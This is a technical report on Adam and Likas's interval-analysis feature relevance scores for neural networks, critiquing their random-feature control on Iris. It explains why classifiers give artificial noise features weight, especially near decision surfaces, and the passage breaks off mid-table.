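The rule that assigns 0 is needed to satisfy the dummy axiom. Suppose the network's output for a flower is 0.3 and a feature has no effect on it. Every value of the feature then gives 0.3, which is outside the target, so without the rule the feature would get the highest possible score.

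However, the same rule gives zero to a feature that moves the output from 0.3 to 0.7, which is a large effect. Adam and Likas describe such a feature as totally irrelevant to the prediction, but the search shows only that the feature can't reach the target by itself. If a slightly different network's output reached 0.81 at one end of the feature's range, there would be a short active stretch, and the score would jump from 0 to nearly 1.

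These rules matter only for flowers whose output misses the target. If the output is well above 0.8, the flower's own value of every feature is active, so the active set can't be empty. In the first Iris experiment, this was true of all but one flower.

### The networks before the control

Adam and Likas trained their two Iris networks, with two and eight hidden units, on all 150 flowers. The training algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the outputs and the correct answers, with a goal of 0.001. Each species has its own output between 0 and 1. (The paper gives the networks four output nodes, "one for each class", which must be a slip, since there are only three classes.)

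Relevance maps show the results, with one map per species and one row per flower. Each row shows every feature's active values in red, inactive values in blue and undefined values in yellow. A wide blue area therefore means a high score. In the network with two hidden units, petal length was the most relevant feature for all three species.

That network misclassified only the 84th flower in the dataset, a *versicolor*, as a *virginica*. Its petals are 5.1 cm long and 1.6 cm wide after conversion from the scaled values. On the *versicolor* map, all four of its measurements fall in blue areas. This pattern follows automatically from the mistake, because the four searches all pass through the same point, the flower itself, where the network's output is either inside the target or outside it. Adam and Likas, however, conclude from the pattern that each value is incompatible with the other three.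 The lengths of the red and blue areas are more informative, since they show how far each measurement would have to change to reverse the answer.

### Adding two columns of random numbers

As a control, Adam and Likas added two artificial features to the dataset, each with uniform random values between −1 and 1. They kept the original labels and trained a new network with two hidden units, using the same algorithm and settings as before. The artificial features added four weights, one from each feature to each hidden unit. Training produced the same error and classification results as before.

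Adam and Likas then drew relevance maps for all six features. For most flowers, the artificial features scored zero, meaning they made no contribution. For a few flowers, the artificial features appeared to contribute. Adam and Likas call this a kind of "random activity", "possibly" due to the feature values lying close to some decision surface.

"Random activity" is a slightly misleading description, because the score isn't random once training ends. The artificial values are random, and a network's starting weights usually are too, but running SIVIA again on the same trained network and flower would give the same result. Interval arithmetic provides guaranteed ranges, so a blue area on an artificial feature's row means that the network's output does leave the target for those values. For these few flowers, then, the artificial feature could change whether the network classified them confidently.

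The phrase "these feature values" could mislead, because the artificial feature's own value in a particular row can't be what brings the flower close to a surface in the relevant sense. The score doesn't depend on that value. If closeness is the explanation, it must come from the flower's four real measurements and, to a lesser extent, the other artificial feature. With a target of [0.8, 1], the relevant surface is the stricter one at 0.8, so the output can cross it without changing the predicted species.

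### How much the control shows

The zeros are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because nearly all 300 scores (two artificial features for each of 150 flowers) could be zero simply because the network classifies most flowers with high confidence. An output of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 4.6, and a feature would have to lower that by 3.2 to bring the output down to 0.8. Real features can score zero for the same reason, as sepal width did in the worked example. A better test would compare how often the artificial features and the sepal measurements scored zero in the same network, but Adam and Likas do not report those numbers.

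The control also consists of a single training run. Different random numbers or starting weights might have produced no affected flowers or several dozen. With only two hidden units, the network had little capacity to fit accidental patterns in the artificial columns. The network with eight hidden units would have been a harder test, but Adam and Likas report no control for it. On the original data, that network's active ranges for sepal length and width split into fragments for the *virginica* flowers, a sign of a more complicated decision surface.

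They also trained the network on the whole dataset, with no held-out data, because they wanted to demonstrate the procedure. That is reasonable for this purpose, but it means the maps cover only flowers the network had already seen. Training pushes the outputs for those flowers towards 1. Outputs for new flowers are often less extreme, so the artificial features might affect a larger share of them.

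The results appear only as maps, with no written account of how many flowers were affected, which ones they were or how high the artificial features scored. Counting the affected flowers on the maps could miss some, because the smallest possible score above zero is tiny. Halving a range of length 2 until the pieces are shorter than 0.001 takes eleven cuts, which makes each of the smallest pieces about 0.05% of the range. An artificial feature that just reached the surface at the end of its range could therefore have a score of 0.0005, too small to see on a printed map.

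Knowing the species of the affected flowers would have helped show whether closeness to a decision surface was the cause. The network should find *setosa* easy, so if closeness was the cause, most of the affected flowers should be *versicolor* or *virginica*, probably in the region where the two overlap. Assuming the retrained network made the same mistake, the misclassified flower's output lay below the target, where a feature scores either zero or, if it can only just bring the output up to the target, close to 1. One of the few high scores could therefore come from this flower and be high largely because of how the score treats mistakes.

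Adam and Likas also didn't measure how far the flowers were from the decision surface, so they couldn't compare the affected flowers with the rest. They could have made a rough check using only the outputs, by seeing whether the affected flowers were the ones nearest to 0.8. The near-surface explanation is a conjecture they offered after seeing the maps, and they qualified it with "possibly".

### The target interval matters too

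Scores depend heavily on the target interval, which the user chooses. Adam and Likas used a wide one, with a radius of 0.2, partly to make the coloured areas easy to see. When they reduced the radius to 0.0001 for the original four features, the active ranges shrank and the scores rose. Some features had only isolated active values left, so they scored 1 under the special rule. Adam and Likas don't state the interval for the control, though it was presumably [0.8, 1] again. With the narrow interval, even a very small response to an artificial feature could have moved the output outside the target, so many more flowers might have been affected.

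Their second experiment shows the effect of an extreme choice of target interval. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and it classified 96.9% of the test images correctly. They then scored all 784 pixels in a selection of the correctly classified images. The target interval for each image ran from the network's output for the correct digit up to 1, so an output of 0.995 gave a target of [0.995, 1]. When the output was already 1, they used [0.9999, 1]. In most cases, therefore, the output was exactly on the edge of the target before any pixel changed.

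A background pixel has a value of −1, the bottom of its range. If making it brighter lowers the output, the only active value is −1 itself. SIVIA can't resolve a single point, so it leaves an undefined piece, and the special rule gives the pixel a score of 1. If making it brighter raises the output, every value is active and the score is 0. The size of the change in output makes almost no difference to the score.

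Adam and Likas noticed that several pixels some distance from the digit seemed to influence the network's decision, but they left the reason open. The choice of target could well be part of it, since it puts each image on the kind of surface they suspected in the Iris control. But these pixels are not artificial features, and even a blank area can carry class information, for example by showing that a stroke needed for a 4 is missing.

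### No follow-up by the original researchers

Adam and Likas posted the preprint in April 2022 and revised it in June 2023. They reworded parts of the mathematical introduction but left the description of the control unchanged. Their plans for further work include deeper networks, more benchmarks, comparisons with other methods and the extraction of rules from relevance maps, but not a closer look at the artificial features.

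Neither researcher appears to have returned to the question. dblp's bibliography page *Stavros P. Adam* lists the work only as a preprint, and another publication list, also titled *Stavros P. Adam*, showed nothing later than 2022 when it was archived in January 2025. Likas has continued to publish, mostly on clustering (grouping unlabelled data), according to the page *Aristidis Likas*. The closest recent title in dblp's *Aristidis Likas* is a 2025 paper on counterfactual explanations for clustering models, which is a different problem.

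Other researchers have since used intervals to explain neural networks, but not to repeat this control. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025) use them to rank the parameters of a trained network by importance. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) compares several ways of describing the region around a pattern in which a classifier's answer stays the same, including one that gives each feature an interval. In a model of heart attack risk, decision boundaries in the other dimensions limited how far those intervals could expand, and some shrank to single points. This fits the idea that the values of a pattern's other features determine how far one feature can vary, but it doesn't show whether closeness to a decision surface caused the scores of the two random columns in the Iris data.

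## Why does a trained classifier respond to a feature with no class information?

For a few flowers, the Iris network's output depended on two columns of random numbers, although these columns could not help it recognise new flowers. This is normal, because training reinforces whatever helps the network fit the training data, including a random column's chance correlation with the labels.

### Chance correlations make noise useful in training

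With 150 patterns, the correlation between a random column and a label has a standard deviation of about 0.08 (1/√149). On average, such a column appears to explain 0.7% of the variation in the labels. The strongest chance correlation tends to grow with the number of columns. Among 1,000 random columns, it is typically about 0.28 in size, and that column appears to explain nearly 8% of the variation.

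Logistic regression, which sets the log-odds to a weighted sum of the features, shows how a coincidence gets into a model. Training looks for the weights that maximise the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the correct labels. Suppose the real features already have their best weights and the artificial feature *a* has a weight of zero. As that weight moves away from zero, the log-likelihood changes at the rate

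Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) aᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on the pattern's class and pᵢ is the predicted probability of class 1. Zero is the best weight only if this sum is exactly zero, so the random numbers would have to cancel perfectly against the model's errors. With continuous random values, this practically never happens.

The weight that training finds instead varies around zero, with a standard deviation of roughly

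1 / √(n × average of p(1 − p) × variance of a).

For the two clouds, the average of p(1 − p) is about 0.058, and a column drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. With 200 patterns, the standard deviation of the artificial feature's weight is then about 0.5. The real features have weights of about 2, so the artificial feature often gets a quarter as much weight as a real one. On average, fitting this weight raises the total log-likelihood of the training data by about 0.5 and lowers that of a new dataset of the same size by about the same amount. A change this small, spread over 200 patterns, is hard to see in the error rate.

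Patterns that the classifier gets right with high confidence have a p(1 − p) close to zero, so they do little to constrain the weight. A classifier trained on an easy dataset can therefore respond to noise more strongly than one would expect from its accuracy.

More flexible models have more ways to use the noise. A decision tree can split on an artificial feature at any of its values, even within a small group of patterns. A neural network can combine the feature with real ones. Each option adds another chance of finding a coincidental match with the class labels, much as another random column would.

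### A forest that memorises the Titanic's passengers

scikit-learn's Titanic example shows what happens when a model has enough capacity to fit every coincidence. The task is to predict which passengers survived from seven real features, such as sex, age, ticket class and fare. Of the two random columns, the numeric one has a different value for every passenger and the categorical one has only three possible values.

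A random forest with no limit on the size of its trees classified 100% of the training passengers correctly, but only 81.4% of those in a separate test set. To fit the training data perfectly, the trees have to separate passengers with almost identical features but different outcomes. The real features may offer no good way to tell apart two men of the same age who travelled in the same class, but the trees can always separate them using the random numeric column, because no two passengers share a value.

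The measured importance of the random columns depends on the method and the data:

| Importance measure | Result for the random columns |
|---|---|
| Impurity, calculated during training | The numeric column ranks among the most important features; the categorical one scores much lower, but above zero |
| Loss of accuracy after shuffling, test data | Both close to zero |
| Loss of accuracy after shuffling, training data | Both rank clearly higher than on the test data |

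The difference between the last two rows is a sign of overfitting. The trees used the random numbers to memorise the fates of passengers in the training data, so shuffling a random column there breaks that link and lowers accuracy. The test data contain no such link, so shuffling the column barely reduces accuracy there, although the trees still use it.

The example then requires every leaf, the end point of a branch, to contain at least 20 training passengers, so a tree can no longer isolate one person by a random number. Training accuracy fell to 81.0%, while test accuracy rose slightly to 83.2%. Both random columns became less important on the training and test data, because the forest had been using them almost entirely to memorise the training passengers. The conclusions about the real features still held.

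### Why impurity scores favour columns with many values

Overfitting explains why both random columns scored above zero, but not why the numeric one scored so much higher. Impurity measures how mixed the classes are in a group of patterns. For two classes, it is usually 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of patterns in one class, so it is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when all the patterns belong to one class. A split on a feature adds to that feature's score whenever it lowers the average impurity.

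Suppose a group contains ten passengers, five of whom survived. A split on a random number puts four survivors in a group of six and the fifth in a group of four. Average impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.42, and this decrease, weighted by the original group's share of the training data, is added to the random column's importance score. A split can never raise average impurity, so splitting on random numbers can increase the score but never reduce it.

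The tree also chooses the best available split, which favours columns with more possible splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare this search to running many statistical tests and keeping the best result. A numeric column with 120 distinct values has 119 possible cut points. A column with two unordered categories allows one split, one with four allows seven, and one with 20 allows more than half a million.

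Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 patterns with random labels and five useless features, one numeric and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Across 1,000 simulations, the impurity score strongly favoured the numeric feature and those with many categories. They then made the two-category feature informative, so that the probability of class 1 was 30% in one category and 70% in the other. Its average impurity score barely rose, and the useless features with many values still outscored it.

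Shuffling gave fairer results on average, but the scores of useless features varied more if they had many categories. When the informative feature was weak, with probabilities of 45% and 55%, it had the highest unscaled shuffling score in only 19% of simulations, no better than picking one of the five features at random. The bias also affected predictions. With the strong version of the feature, the standard forest misclassified 40% of new patterns. A forest that sampled its training patterns without replacement and chose features using a test that accounts for the number of categories misclassified 34%, compared with the lowest possible error rate of 30%.

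Standard random forests sample with replacement, so each tree sees some patterns two or three times and others not at all. This exaggerates any chance association already in the data. When Strobl and colleagues tested whether the useless features were independent of the labels, this resampling alone shifted the p-values towards zero, most of all for features with many categories.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, worked out how large the total impurity score of all the noise features in a tree can get. On average, it is at most

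C × d × log(np) / m,

where d is the maximum depth of the tree, n the number of patterns, p the number of features, m the minimum number of patterns in a leaf, and C a constant. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of each other and of the real features, as columns of random numbers are. If all the features are categorical with a limited number of categories, log(np) shrinks to log p. Raising the minimum leaf size from 1 to 20 makes the bound 20 times smaller even before any reduction in depth. At the other extreme, if every feature is noise and the tree grows until each leaf is pure, the noise features share credit for all the variation in the labels.

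Part of the problem is that the forest uses the same patterns to choose its splits and to score them. Li and colleagues show that a feature's impurity score equals the covariance between the labels and the feature's contributions to the tree's predictions, calculated on the training data. They recalculate it on the patterns left out of each tree's random sample, where a split that worked by chance has no advantage. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) developed another correction, which removes the score's dependence on the number of categories and takes almost no extra time. A corrected score better indicates which features help with new data, but it doesn't stop a forest from responding to noise.

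### Neural networks have no preference for the original columns

A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so it can leave out a useless feature entirely. A fully connected neural network has no built-in way to do this, because every input feeds into every unit of the first hidden layer. The network also starts with random weights on all its inputs, so an artificial feature influences the output before training begins, and training has to remove that influence.

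Suppose a table has a useful column x and an artificial column a. Rotating the data by 45 degrees replaces them with (x + a)/√2 and (x − a)/√2. The table contains the same information, but both columns are now half signal and half noise, which makes the problem harder for a decision tree. A fully connected network is rotation invariant, meaning that it does equally well with either version. It therefore gains nothing from having all the noise in a single column, where it would be easiest to ignore.

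Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, explain where the invariance comes from. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and this sum stays the same if the weights rotate along with the data. If the starting weights come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, the rotated weights are as likely as the original ones. Gradient descent reduces the error by repeatedly adding multiples of the training patterns to each unit's weights, so if the data are rotated, the weights stay rotated in the same way throughout training.

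Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that for any rotation-invariant method there is a simple problem on which the number of patterns needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features. The class in this problem depends only on whether one feature exceeds a threshold. With a good feature selection method, the number of patterns needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

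Ng's result matters most when there are more features than patterns. Warmuth and colleagues extended the argument to larger datasets with noisy labels. In their linear problem, one of d features determines the outcome apart from random noise with variance σ², and there are m patterns per feature. Any rotation-invariant method then has an average excess error of at least

((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m).

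More patterns reduce this error, but some simple methods without the invariance do better by a factor of roughly d / log d, which is more than 100 for a thousand features, ignoring constants.

Two experiments from this period showed the effect on real data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared neural networks and tree-based models on 45 datasets, and used the classification tasks with numerical features to look for the causes of the performance gap. Adding random Gaussian columns widened the gap between the simplest networks and the other models, while removing the least important features narrowed it. Randomly rotating the data reversed the ranking, putting the networks ahead of the trees. The fully connected networks kept their accuracy, as the theory predicts, while the trees became less accurate.

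Warmuth and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units on Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The network classified 85% of test images correctly. They then doubled the number of inputs by adding a random noise pixel for every real one. Accuracy fell to 71%, and the weights on the noise pixels were almost the same size as those on the image pixels.

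Warmuth and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the network. They replaced each weight in the first layer with the product of two numbers, u × v, and trained both. Each number changes at a rate proportional to the other, so weights that start to grow then grow faster, while small ones stay small. This network kept its 85% accuracy with the noise pixels present, and gave the image pixels much larger weights than the noise pixels.

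The theory doesn't cover networks trained with Adam, a popular algorithm that breaks the invariance by adjusting the step size separately for each weight. Breaking the invariance doesn't necessarily help, because methods of this kind tended to learn the noise before the signal in the linear problems that Warmuth and colleagues analysed. Noise would in any case have harmed the Iris network much less than a network with hundreds of noise pixels, because the Iris network had only four real features and two artificial ones.

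### What regularisation and more data change

Regularisation means discouraging a model from fitting the training data too closely, often by adding a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, shrinks the weight on an artificial feature but almost never to exactly zero, because the penalty on a very small weight is negligible. It also leaves the model rotation invariant, since rotating a set of weights doesn't change the sum of their squares.

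An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, so even a tiny weight has to improve the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. In logistic regression, the weight on *a* stays at exactly zero unless the absolute value of Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) aᵢ is greater than the penalty's strength. For the two clouds with 200 patterns, this sum is typically about 2 in absolute value, so a penalty of strength 5 would almost always remove the artificial feature. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the real features and could remove a weak one.

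Ng compared the two penalties on simulated data with 100 training patterns and one relevant feature. As the total number of features rose to 1,000, the error rate stayed low with the L1 penalty, but with the L2 penalty it rapidly approached 50%, the same as guessing.

More data weakens chance correlations, but slowly. In the two-cloud example without a penalty, a hundred times as many patterns make the typical weight on the artificial feature ten times smaller:

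| Patterns | Typical chance correlation with the label | Typical weight on *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

This improvement depends on the model staying the same size. A forest whose trees grow until every leaf is pure becomes larger as the dataset grows, and memorises the new patterns as well. Accordingly, the bound that Li and colleagues derived doesn't shrink with the number of patterns unless the minimum leaf size also increases.

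### Tabular models since 2025

Most of the leading neural networks for tables no longer have the weakness that Grinsztajn and colleagues found. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced the second version of TabPFN, which outperformed tuned tree-based models on most of their test datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They trained it once, on about 100 million artificial tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to classify, it makes predictions without further training. It keeps a separate representation for every cell, so it does not immediately mix the columns.

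Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN 1,500 simulated rows with two informative features and between 2 and 510 random ones. It separated the classes well throughout. In a table with six random features, those six had negligible SHAP values. They suggest that TabPFN's training on artificial tables may be responsible, because a coincidence memorised from one table is useless in the next, but they call this speculative.

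Other models of the same type are more sensitive to noise. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, added permuted copies to 42 real datasets until there were seven artificial columns for every real one. The models had to predict a number rather than a class, so the researchers measured performance by R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain.

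| Model | Median fall in R² |
|---|---|
| TabDPT 1.2 | 0.0713 |
| TabICL v2 | 0.0026 |
| TabPFN v3 | 0.0017 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.0014 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.0011 |

Zhao and colleagues also measured the response directly by shuffling one artificial column in the rows to be predicted, holding everything else fixed, and recording how far the predictions moved. TabDPT's predictions moved more than TabPFN v2's on all 42 datasets, and the median shift was over 8.5 times as large. TabPFN v2's predictions still moved slightly. In both models, the real features had a much larger effect than the artificial ones, so TabDPT was not simply more sensitive to everything.

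Unlike TabPFN, TabDPT condenses each row into a single unit before comparing rows. To test whether this matters, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks of both designs on identical artificial tasks. The design that kept columns separate came much closer to the best possible predictions when only one feature mattered, but the two designs performed almost equally well when all features mattered. Deeper networks of the other design could also learn to ignore noise, so Zhao and colleagues don't conclude that separate columns are essential.

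Their analysis also shows that even the best possible predictor gives an artificial feature some weight. When exactly one feature matters, this predictor multiplies each feature's apparent effect by the probability that it is the relevant one and shrinks the result slightly. With ten features, 100 patterns and outcome noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, a useless feature typically appears to have an effect of about 0.15. If the relevant feature has an apparent effect of 1, the probability that a given useless feature is the relevant one is less than one in a billion, and its weight is practically zero. If the relevant feature's apparent effect is only 0.3, that probability rises to about 7.5%, and each useless feature keeps a weight of about 0.011. An artificial feature keeps this weight because limited data and a weak signal do not rule out that it is the relevant one.

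## Why does the response show up near a decision surface?

A classifier that gives an artificial feature some weight may apply that weight to every pattern, so it isn't obvious why only a few Iris flowers had scores above zero. Adam and Likas pointed to a nearby decision surface as the explanation but gave no derivation. The derivation below is new to this report. It uses the simplest classifier that responds to an artificial feature, which is enough to show when their explanation works, how large the scores get and which surface matters.

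### When an artificial feature can cross the threshold

Suppose a classifier has

log-odds = s + w·a.

Here s is the combined contribution of the real features (such as 2x₁ + 2x₂ for the two clouds), *a* is an artificial feature between −1 and 1, and w is its small positive weight. A negative weight gives the same results with the direction of *a* reversed. Let t be the threshold, also in log-odds. The margin m = s − t is how far the pattern lies above or below the threshold without the artificial feature.

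As *a* goes from −1 to 1, the log-odds go from s − w to s + w. They cross the threshold only if m lies between −w and w. For all other patterns, no value of the artificial feature can move the output across the surface.

Inside this band, the active values are those for which s + wa ≥ t, or a ≥ −m/w. They cover a length of 1 + m/w out of a total of 2, so the interval score is

R = 1 − (1 + m/w)/2 = (1 − m/w)/2.

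The score is 0 above the band because every value of *a* is active there. It is also 0 below the band, where no value is active and the special rule for an empty active set assigns 0.

With the target [0.8, 1], the threshold is t = ln 4, or about 1.386. If w = 0.3, the scores are:

| Real contribution s | Output when a = 0 | Margin m | Active values of *a* | Score R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 3.61 | all | 0 |
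| 1.6 | 0.832 | 0.21 | above −0.71 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.11 | above −0.38 | 0.31 |
| 1.2 | 0.769 | −0.19 | above 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | −0.39 | none | 0 |

This affects patterns whose real features alone would give an output between about 0.75 and 0.84. Within that band, the score rises as s falls, because fewer values of *a* can keep the output above 0.8. It reaches 0.99 at s = 1.09, then drops to 0 at s = 1.08. The highest scores therefore go to patterns whose real features alone would give an output just short of the target.

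This roughly fits the Iris control, because when a network classifies most flowers with high confidence, only a few fall inside the band.

### A smaller weight affects fewer patterns, but just as strongly

The score depends on m and w only through their ratio. If w falls from 0.3 to 0.03, the band becomes ten times narrower, but the scores inside it still run from 0 to 1. A high score for an artificial feature therefore does not indicate that the classifier relies on it heavily.

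The two clouds show how many patterns this involves. For a pattern's own class, the log-odds from the real features have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.8, so roughly 9% of patterns fall within any one-unit stretch around the 0.8 threshold. Combining this with the typical weights that training gives an artificial feature produces these estimates:

| Patterns | Typical weight w | Share of patterns affected | Number affected | Average score among them |
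|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 9% | 18 | about 0.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.16 | 3% | 60 | about 0.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.9% | 180 | about 0.5 |

With more data, the artificial feature's average score falls and a smaller share of patterns show spurious relevance. The number of patterns with surprising scores still grows, because the feature's typical weight shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

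Near the surface, a weak feature can be almost as restricted as a strong one, and the artificial feature can even outrank a real one. Suppose a real feature in the pattern with s = 1.2 and a = 0 has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.5. It would have to rise to 0.59 to bring the output up to 0.8, so its active values cover only about a fifth of its range and it scores 0.80. The artificial feature scores 0.81, although its weight is less than a sixth as large.

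Greater confidence does not necessarily remove the effect either. Multiplying all the weights by ten, including w, pushes most outputs much closer to 0 or 1. The classifier now reaches 0.8 when s + wa is 0.139 instead of 1.386, so the surface moves towards the class boundary, but the band keeps the same width in the original s. The effect depends on the size of the artificial feature's weight relative to the real ones and on how many patterns lie near the surface's new position.

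### Which surface, and what counts as near

The model can be drawn in a plane, with *s* on the horizontal axis and *a* on the vertical axis. The decision surface is the line *s* + *wa* = *t*. If *w* is zero, the line is vertical, so moving a pattern up or down never crosses it, however close the pattern is, and the artificial feature scores zero. A small weight tilts the line slightly, so a vertical move can cross it. Closeness to the surface therefore produces spurious relevance only if the classifier also responds to the feature.

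The pattern has to be near the surface in its real features. In the two-cloud example, a margin of 0.3 corresponds to a distance of only about 0.11 in the plane of x₁ and x₂, where each cloud has a standard deviation of 1. Along the artificial feature's axis, the surface can be much further away. The pattern with s = 1.6 crosses the surface at a = −0.71, so if its actual value of *a* is 1, the crossing is 1.71 units away, which is most of the feature's range. The pattern's score is 0.14 whatever its actual value of *a*.

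The response appears near the edge of the target interval, which may differ from the class boundary. With w = 0.3, the artificial feature scores 0.48 for the pattern (0.4, 0.3), whose output is just above the 0.8 threshold. It scores 0 for the pattern (0.2, −0.2), which lies exactly on the class boundary, because no value of *a* can raise the output from 0.5 to 0.8. Changing the target to [0.5, 1] would change the scores to 0 for the first pattern and 0.5 for the second.

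Adam and Likas also drew maps for the outputs that should stay low, using the target [0, 0.2]. The edge of that target is at a log-odds of −1.386, so a flower can be near a surface for one species' output and far from any surface for another's.

Their MNIST experiment, in which the target started at the network's own output for each image, is a special case. If a pattern's own artificial value is a₀, the active values in the additive model are simply those above a₀, and the score is

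R = (1 + a₀)/2.

For a negative weight, the score is (1 − a₀)/2. The size of the weight cancels out, so a weight of one millionth would give the same score as a weight of 10, provided the search can detect the difference. This is also the only case where the feature's own value determines the score.

### How other scores behave near the surface

The interval score is zero outside the band because it depends only on whether the output crosses a threshold. Other scores may not show the same effect. The values below are from the same model with w = 0.3. The gradients are calculated with *a* = 0. The share of attribution is calculated with *a* = 1, a reference point with log-odds of 0, and real contributions that are all positive.

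| Score for the artificial feature | s = 5 | s = 1.5 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score, target [0.8, 1] | 0 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Gradient of the probability | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| Gradient of the log-odds | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share of total attribution | 6% | 17% | 75% |
| Can it change the predicted class alone? | no | no | yes |

The interval score detects the pattern near 0.8. Three of the other measures respond most strongly near the class boundary, and the gradient of the log-odds does not respond to either surface.

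### Gradients of the probability

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one input changes slightly. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) used the gradient of the predicted probability as a local score for each feature. In a two-dimensional example where one class filled a triangle, the gradients were largest along the triangle's edges, where the prediction changed from one class to the other.

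In the additive model, the gradient for the artificial feature is

p(1 − p)·w.

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the artificial feature scores about 25 times higher for a pattern on the class boundary than for one classified with 99% confidence.

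The scores of real features grow by the same factor, however. A feature with a weight of 2 goes from 0.02 to 0.5, while the artificial feature goes from 0.003 to 0.075, so the ratio between them stays at 0.15. Counting every score above 0.05 as relevant will therefore produce spurious relevance near the boundary, but ranking the features within each pattern will give the same order as before.

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) reports the same factor in trained image classifiers. If the gradients of the class scores before conversion to probabilities vary little between classes and inputs, the gradient of the correct class's probability, p, should be roughly proportional to p(1 − p). For ten classes, the paper's approximate upper limit on the gradient's length is about a third higher than its lower limit. The researchers checked these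 limits on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and the measured gradients followed them closely. They measured the gradient's length over all pixels together, so the results support the scaling factor but don't show how much of the gradient fell on uninformative inputs.

The gradient can be small even when the prediction is wrong. Novak and colleagues found misclassified images whose gradients were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The factor is also tiny when a network is confidently wrong, because p, the probability of the correct class, is then close to 0.

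Saturation, where the gradient shrinks toward zero at high confidence, hides real features as well as artificial ones. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, with the middle one in a different class from the outer two. Only the horizontal coordinate matters, yet its gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster, where the probability peaks. They suggest using the second derivative there, which shows that moving left or right would change the prediction. This also fails if the probability is completely flat.

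*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025), which studies methods that highlight the image regions behind a prediction, gives an extreme example. The network ResNet-18 identified an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, so the factor p(1 − p) was below 10⁻¹⁵. A map based on the probability failed to highlight the animal, but a map based on the class score before conversion to a probability worked. The first map would have given an artificial feature almost no score, but it gave the axolotl almost no score too, so a low score there would be little evidence that the method can recognise noise.

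### Gradients of the log-odds

In the additive model, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to *a* is w for every pattern, so the score is small everywhere, with no band or peak at a surface. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, make the general point that for linear classifiers, several common gradient methods describe the direction of the decision boundary, which is the same for every input. If the Iris network had been additive and Adam and Likas had used this kind of score, either every flower would have shown spurious relevance or none would.

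With more than two classes, the comparison becomes more complicated. Many networks compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and use the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the gradient of the probability of class c:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − Σ p_i · ∂z_i/∂x),

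where z_i is the logit of class i. The probability responds only to the difference between the gradient for its own logit and the average gradient over all the classes. If an artificial feature raises every logit equally, it has no effect on any prediction and the formula gives it zero. The gradient of a single logit does not, so a method that uses it would report spurious relevance for every pattern, however far from a surface. Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks with identical probabilities can differ in this way.

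Under the formula, the ranking of features can also change from pattern to pattern. Suppose that in a classifier for the three Iris species, a real feature lowers the *setosa* logit at a rate of 2, and an artificial feature lowers the *virginica* logit at a rate of 0.3. For a flower with probabilities of 90% for *versicolor*, 9.99% for *virginica* and 0.01% for *setosa*, the gradient is 0.027 for the artificial feature and 0.0002 for the real one. If *setosa* and *virginica* swap probabilities, the real feature's gradient is thousands of times larger than the artificial one's. The ranking is fixed in the two-class model because there is only one boundary.

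Using logits avoids saturation, but a logit map can also highlight regions that support another class. In a picture containing a cat and a boxer dog, Cai found that the logit map for "tiger cat" highlighted the dog too, while the probability map did not. Cai shows that the probability map is built from differences between the logit maps of the target class and the other classes, and this subtracts regions that support another class.

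### Shares of the total attribution

Some methods report each feature's contribution as a percentage of the total. In the additive model, an artificial feature with w = 0.3 and a = 1 contributes 0.3 relative to a = 0. If the real contributions add up to 4, its share is 0.3/4.3, or 7%. If they add up to 0.4, its share is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. The artificial feature has the same effect on the log-odds in both cases, but its share is larger in the second because the real contributions add up to less.

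This depends on the reference point and on how the pattern came to be near the boundary:

| Pattern (x₁, x₂) | Reference point | Real contributions | Share of artificial feature |
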